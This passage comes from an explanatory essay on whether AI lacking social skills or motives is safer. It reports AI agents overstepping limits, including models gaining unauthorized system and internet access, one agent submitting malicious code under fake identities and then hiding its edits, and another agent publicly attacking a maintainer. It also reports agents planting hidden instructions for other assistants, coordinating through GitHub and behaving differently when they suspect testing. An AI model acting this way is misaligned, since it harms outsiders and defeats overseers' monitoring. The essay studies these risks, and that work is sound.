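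A stricter test would be to train a system only on what people knew in 1859 and see whether it could prove the hypothesis. It would have to invent much of the mathematics that people have developed since. AlphaGo Zero did something like this for Go, but mathematics is far larger than Go and has no final score for judging which new concepts are worth developing. The proofs therefore show what a machine can do with the human record and very little human company, but not what it could do without that record.

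Scientists usually rely on one another to catch mistakes, but in mathematics a lone machine may now need little of that help. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and reading it at a line per second without stopping would take almost 200 days. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, were able to certify the proof the next day because software did the checking.

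### Fields that need experiments, materials and time

Few other subjects have anything like Lean. To confirm that a drug is safe or that a new alloy will last for decades, someone has to make it and observe it over time, because checking each step of an argument isn't enough.

Yudkowsky accepts that waiting reduces the benefit of fast thinking. He imagines AI researchers whose minds run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay as they are, and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. To see what this assumes, let w be the share of a project's time that people spend waiting, and let thinking become s times faster. The whole project then becomes

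1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Yudkowsky's guess holds only if waiting takes up no more than about 2 percent of the time. That might be possible in AI research if the fast researchers chose small, quick experiments, as he expects them to. It is much less likely in medicine, where a study that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast anyone thinks. In a field where waiting takes up half of the time, even thinking a million times faster only doubles the rate of progress.

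The amount of waiting is fixed in the formula, but a mind of higher quality could reduce it. It might learn from one well-chosen experiment what people would learn from fifty, or calculate a result instead of testing it. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that can work out which protein will fold into any given shape. In principle it could design its own biological machinery, including machines that build copies of themselves, and would then hardly need the human economy. That would be a very large step, because the designs would have to work with very little testing. Somebody would also have to make the first proteins, though an AI with money could order them from a laboratory that didn't know what they were for.

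The need to wait also has little to do with being alone, since a whole society of superintelligent machines would have to wait for the same alloy to corrode. A society does have laboratories, mines and factories, so it can run thousands of experiments at once. A solitary AI would be at a real disadvantage until it had access to such things, but it could have that access without belonging to a culture. In software and mathematics, it would hardly face this obstacle.

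### Would it keep people for their ideas?

Levy thinks that a machine without culture is less of a threat than people suppose, and he expects superhuman machines that do take up culture to have good reason to look after people. He argues that groups think better when their members start from different assumptions, because members who all think alike tend to overlook the same possibilities and push one another towards extreme views. He cites evidence that even ignorant dissent can help a group. Machines could try to simulate this variety, but he thinks it may be more efficient to use the variety that human cultures already have. The machines would then want people to live well enough to keep exploring questions that interest the machines.

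He also thinks people could keep up to some extent, because useful inventions spread even between rivals. Human Go players, for example, improved after AlphaGo. If people keep borrowing what machines invent, the gap between them might not become so wide that people have nothing to add.

Levy concedes that machines might simulate variety well enough to do without people. Current systems do this badly, as the debates between copies of one model suggest. But a superhuman AI could design minds that differed from one another much more than people do. Yudkowsky argues that all human minds occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, because people share almost all of their genes and have the same kind of brain. Humanity may therefore not be a very good source of variety for an AI that needs it.

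Even if human variety were irreplaceable, a small number of people might provide nearly all of it. As a rough illustration, suppose the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for combining correlated estimates, averaging the views of 100 people is then as good as averaging about nine independent estimates. The equivalent number is 9.9 for 1,000 people and 10 for eight billion, so an AI that kept 1,000 people would keep 99 percent of the benefit. A larger population would be worth more for invention, because a rare new idea might come from anyone, but Levy gives no reason to think the AI would need everybody.

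The AI wouldn't need people to be free, either. They would have to think independently about its questions, and people who live in fear probably do that badly. But they could be comfortable and outspoken and still have no say over their laws, their land or how many children they had. Levy begins his paper by describing a future in which people are "pampered pets" as one of several worries. If the machines value knowledge, his argument makes extinction somewhat less likely, but it does much less to rule out that future.

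Human ideas would also have to be worth more to the AI than what it could gain by using people's land and energy for something else. The value of those ideas may shrink as machines improve, as the value of human help did in chess.

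## Does an AI without social skills or social motives pose less of a threat?

An AI that had no use for people's ideas might still need people to do things for it, such as approving a payment or unlocking a door. Getting their help would be harder if it didn't understand them. Some researchers have therefore suggested building AI that knows as little as possible about human minds, so that it lacks social skills however many people it deals with. An AI could also lack social motives, so that it felt no sympathy for anyone and didn't care what anyone thought of it.

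### The case for an AI that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant ask safety researchers to put more work into systems that don't use "human models". A system learns these models of what people approve of, or of how they think and behave, from evidence such as people's statements and choices. Many plans for safe AI rely on them because human values are hard to write down and having a machine learn them seems easier.

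Their main worry is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of humans. For example, people might ask a powerful AI to design a city's transport system and first test it on made-up cities, where its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found designs that only look good, since those could be easier to find than good ones.

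Suppose half of the designs are good, and reviewers accept every good one. If they also accept 5 percent of the bad ones, about 95 percent of the designs they accept are good. If the AI learns what impresses them, and they then accept 60 percent of the bad ones, that share falls to about 63 percent. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

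Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI ignorant of people could still have flaws that reviewers miss. If people keep adjusting an AI until they see no more flaws, any that remain will tend to be ones they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than it would be for an AI that can work out for itself what reviewers will miss.

A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide its actions or manipulate the people in charge. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, the result is worse when the goal is about human happiness than when it is about abstract puzzles. And if an AI cares about people, criminals can try to control it by threatening those people.

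Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a similar idea called STEM AI, in which developers train a system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger assesses each proposal on whether its training goal is good, whether the system would adopt that goal, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the result would be useful enough. A STEM AI might be useful enough if people mainly wanted new materials or proofs, but not if they wanted a manager or a negotiator.

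AlphaZero knew nothing about people, but developers have since concentrated on language models, which learn about them from almost everything they read.

### What ignorance would cost

People rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks for the fastest possible bus network may not think to add that passengers hate changing buses three times with luggage. An AI that understood people could guess this. If the AI lacked that understanding, somebody would have to write down every such requirement, and would probably miss some. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this drawback. They add that even a machine that could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom wouldn't obviously lead to a good future, because the outcome would depend on how people used it.

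A capable system might also work out a lot about people from its tasks. A transport problem includes when people travel and how far they will walk. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Human psychology would also be hard to remove from a language model's training data, because novels, emails, court judgments and even comments in code show how people think. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would probably remove most of what people have written. Filtering seems more practical for a narrow subject, such as instructions for committing a particular kind of fraud.

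Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, because these are worth having only if they are very good.

A system that couldn't manipulate anyone could still do serious harm. A STEM AI might have enough knowledge of chemistry and biology to design a weapon, and it could attack software without talking to anyone. OpenAI has reported that during security tests with reduced safeguards, several of its models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet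 by mistake. Semafor notes that the hacks the two companies had disclosed involved no obvious attempt to con humans. These models did have extensive knowledge of people, but they apparently didn't need it to break in.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, a model tried to con people during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AI agents had to solve problems such as finding protected data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

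In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

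Here the project's security depended partly on a person's judgement, and the agent tried to influence that person. A system that understood software equally well but knew nothing about people could have written the code. It probably wouldn't have known that a maintainer is more likely to give in when several people seem to want a change. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI considers the deception a by-product of the agent's pursuit of the task. Kumar and Garrabrant feared this kind of behaviour, in which knowledge of people gives a system that goes wrong more ways to do damage.

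But the attempt failed, so it isn't evidence that models are unusually good at manipulating people. The conditions were also unusual, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. In other runs, though, it misbehaved despite having the right instructions. AISI hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone. Without social skills, it might have looked for another technical route.

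An agent has also pressured a maintainer outside a test. After a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected code from an agent running on the OpenClaw software, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). An agent that didn't understand reputations would have had no reason to try this.

### Would a mind without social motives be ruthless?

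The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that a superintelligent AI would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he points out that an AI couldn't invent a new science or run a company for years by acting at random. He thinks it could find the right actions in only two practical ways: by searching for actions that would achieve its goals, or by imitating people.

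A search for the most effective action includes no moral limits unless somebody adds them. If the goal is to make a person happy, drugging them might score best. Given a rule against lying, the system will look for lies that won't be caught. Byrnes says that researchers who built such systems before language models took over saw this behavior all the time. He objects to ruthless programs that act freely in the world, but not to ones that play chess or design chips.

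People also plan ahead, so Byrnes has to explain why most of them aren't ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he credits what he calls "Approval Reward". People feel good when friends or people they admire are pleased with them, and they get some of the same feeling from imagining it. Someone saving for a car feels proud each time she puts money aside, long before she can drive it. In the same way, people can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

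Byrnes doesn't think an engineer could produce this by pressing a reward button whenever she noticed a robot following the rules, because the robot would learn to want her to notice it following them. Human brains avoid this problem because their reward system responds to the person's own thoughts, so even planning to cheat can feel bad. He says nobody yet knows how to build a reward system like that into a machine.

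His theory of which brain circuits are responsible is speculative, but the argument depends only on the claim that people's restraint comes from particular motives and not from their intelligence. This seems plausible, because clever people who lack such motives can be very dangerous.

Language models are a harder case because they learn by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts that this gives the models some of people's restraint, but he doesn't think imitation could make them superintelligent. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop a new science there, as humans did on Earth, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to choose ideas by how well they help achieve goals, and that over the centuries this would erase what the models had learned from people.

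The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that language models can go further beyond human knowledge than Byrnes expected. His argument could still hold, because he also claims that any language model that reached superintelligence would have to do so through goal-directed search. One reader objected that a model that starts out imitating people might keep human-like goals as further training makes it more capable. Humans have invented a great deal without most of them becoming ruthless, so invention doesn't require ruthlessness. It is still an open question whether a machine would avoid becoming ruthless as it grew more inventive.

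### Knowing better and doing it anyway

AISI's follow-up to the July incident gives some evidence about how firmly models hold the restraint they learn from people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on.

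After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

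A model can learn human moral judgements well enough to state them and still not act on them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks, though they say their evidence for this is indirect. That would fit Byrnes's fear about goal-directed training.

The model often included an excuse in its reasoning, however, which makes it look unlike a simple ruthless planner. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. One reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers also have. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a similar habit in people, who may avoid thinking about someone else's suffering because it is unpleasant, or stop seeing the sufferer as a person. The model may only have copied this habit from human writing. Either way, Järviniemi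 and colleagues warn that such excuses can mislead anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason given when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
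| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low score doesn't always mean that a model has scruples. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better than it did, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their behaviour. If they held back for that reason, they may have learned something closer to avoiding detection than to avoiding harm. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret. In 89 percent of runs, it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently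 than it would in a real exercise.

### Status, rivalry and loyalty

Social motives also drive much human violence. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) mentions loyalty to one's own group and resentment of free riders as motives to expect in an intelligent social species, and points out that an AI's motives could be far less human than an alien's. An AI without social motives wouldn't seek revenge for an insult or massacre a village because of its religion.

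Byrnes's own theory, in *Social drives 1*, is that one brain circuit underlies both kindness and cruelty. The circuit produces four kinds of reward, and which one a person feels depends on whether she sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about her.

| | The other person isn't thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
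| Friend | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she enjoys the enemy's suffering | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

A developer who copied the whole circuit into a machine would therefore get spite as well as sympathy. The circuit's friendlier motives also have drawbacks. Approval Reward leads to status-seeking, and its effects depend on whose approval someone wants; a gang member, for example, may be violent because his friends admire violence. Sympathy can lead someone to help one person at another's expense.

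Rewarding a machine for pleasing people may make it less honest. TweakTown's *Scientists discover AI becomes sociopathic when rewarded with social media points* reports on a Stanford experiment in which language models addressed voters, social media users and customers, and rewarding them for success, such as more likes, led to more lying and misinformation. Byrnes would predict this, because the reward depended on the audience's reaction, not on the model's honesty.

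Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes another suggestion, from researchers at the University of Southern California, to give AI a sense of its own vulnerability. A machine that could be hurt might find it easier to care about others who can be hurt. It might also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

On balance, a lack of social motives seems more dangerous in a very capable machine than in a person. People need others' cooperation to do harm on a large scale. A dictator, for example, needs an army that is loyal to him or fears him. But a machine that can run thousands of copies of itself doesn't need anyone's loyalty, so it could lack the motives that restrain people and still be able to act on a large scale. It could also harm people without hating them, as a company that drains a marsh harms the frogs there. This applies only to a machine with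 goals out in the world, so a chess program isn't a threat even though it has no social motives.

### Does separation from people make AI dangerous?

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, is more concerned with how AI relates to people than with its internal properties. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that separating digital systems from people makes them dangerous, because they lose the feedback that keeps a system stable. He thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as institutions such as religions and democracies, which can do things no individual can. He wants AI to extend relationships like these. One of his examples is the Japanese practice of kaizen, in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so they could improve their own part of it.

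The July incident partly supports Weyl. Human feedback stopped the attack when the maintainer refused the code. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and discovered the problem only because its security team noticed unusual internet traffic. But contact with people also made the attack possible, since the agent couldn't have reached the maintainer without internet access.

The direction of contact therefore matters, because people can closely watch and correct a system without letting it act on the outside world. The agents in AISI's test were in nearly the opposite position, since they could contact strangers while nobody was watching them closely. Weyl might answer that a system that can't act on the world isn't much use, and for many jobs he would be right. But his own examples also show that feedback from people isn't enough to make a system safe, since corporations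 are full of people and some still poison rivers.

Feedback also teaches a system about the people who give it, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Every correction reveals something about what reviewers notice and miss. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping some of their checks out of training. The system would still get plenty of feedback, and the withheld checks would give people at least some evidence about it, because it wouldn't have been trained to pass them.

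### Agents that find one another

AISI ran its tests as separate attempts, but one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them. This was social learning under the wide definition, because the later agents learned from what another agent had produced. Nobody had given the agents a shared memory, but the public website served as one. In OpenAI's incident, the models also communicated through unauthorized channels. So a developer who starts up an AI alone can't rely on it staying isolated if it can write where other AIs can read.

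This makes tests harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), but some agents had used what earlier ones left behind, so we can't take that rate as the chance that a fresh agent would misbehave. Testing one isolated agent avoids this problem but can't show what agents would do once they found one another.

Collusion would also weaken any arrangement in which AI systems check one another. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the second and third approve whatever the first approves, one in ten gets through, and if all three are helping the attacker, every attack does.

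The agents' behavior in AISI's test fell well short of a conspiracy against people. They had all been given the same task, and using a tool that someone else has left behind is an ordinary way to solve a problem. They didn't treat all AI systems as allies, either. The agent behind the malicious code also targeted other people's AI coding assistants by trying to plant hidden instructions for them to follow.

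Cooperation of this kind also requires very little understanding of human beings. An agent that leaves a note for a copy of itself only has to write something it would understand, in a place where it would look. Developers who managed to build an AI that knew nothing about human psychology would still have to keep its copies from working together.
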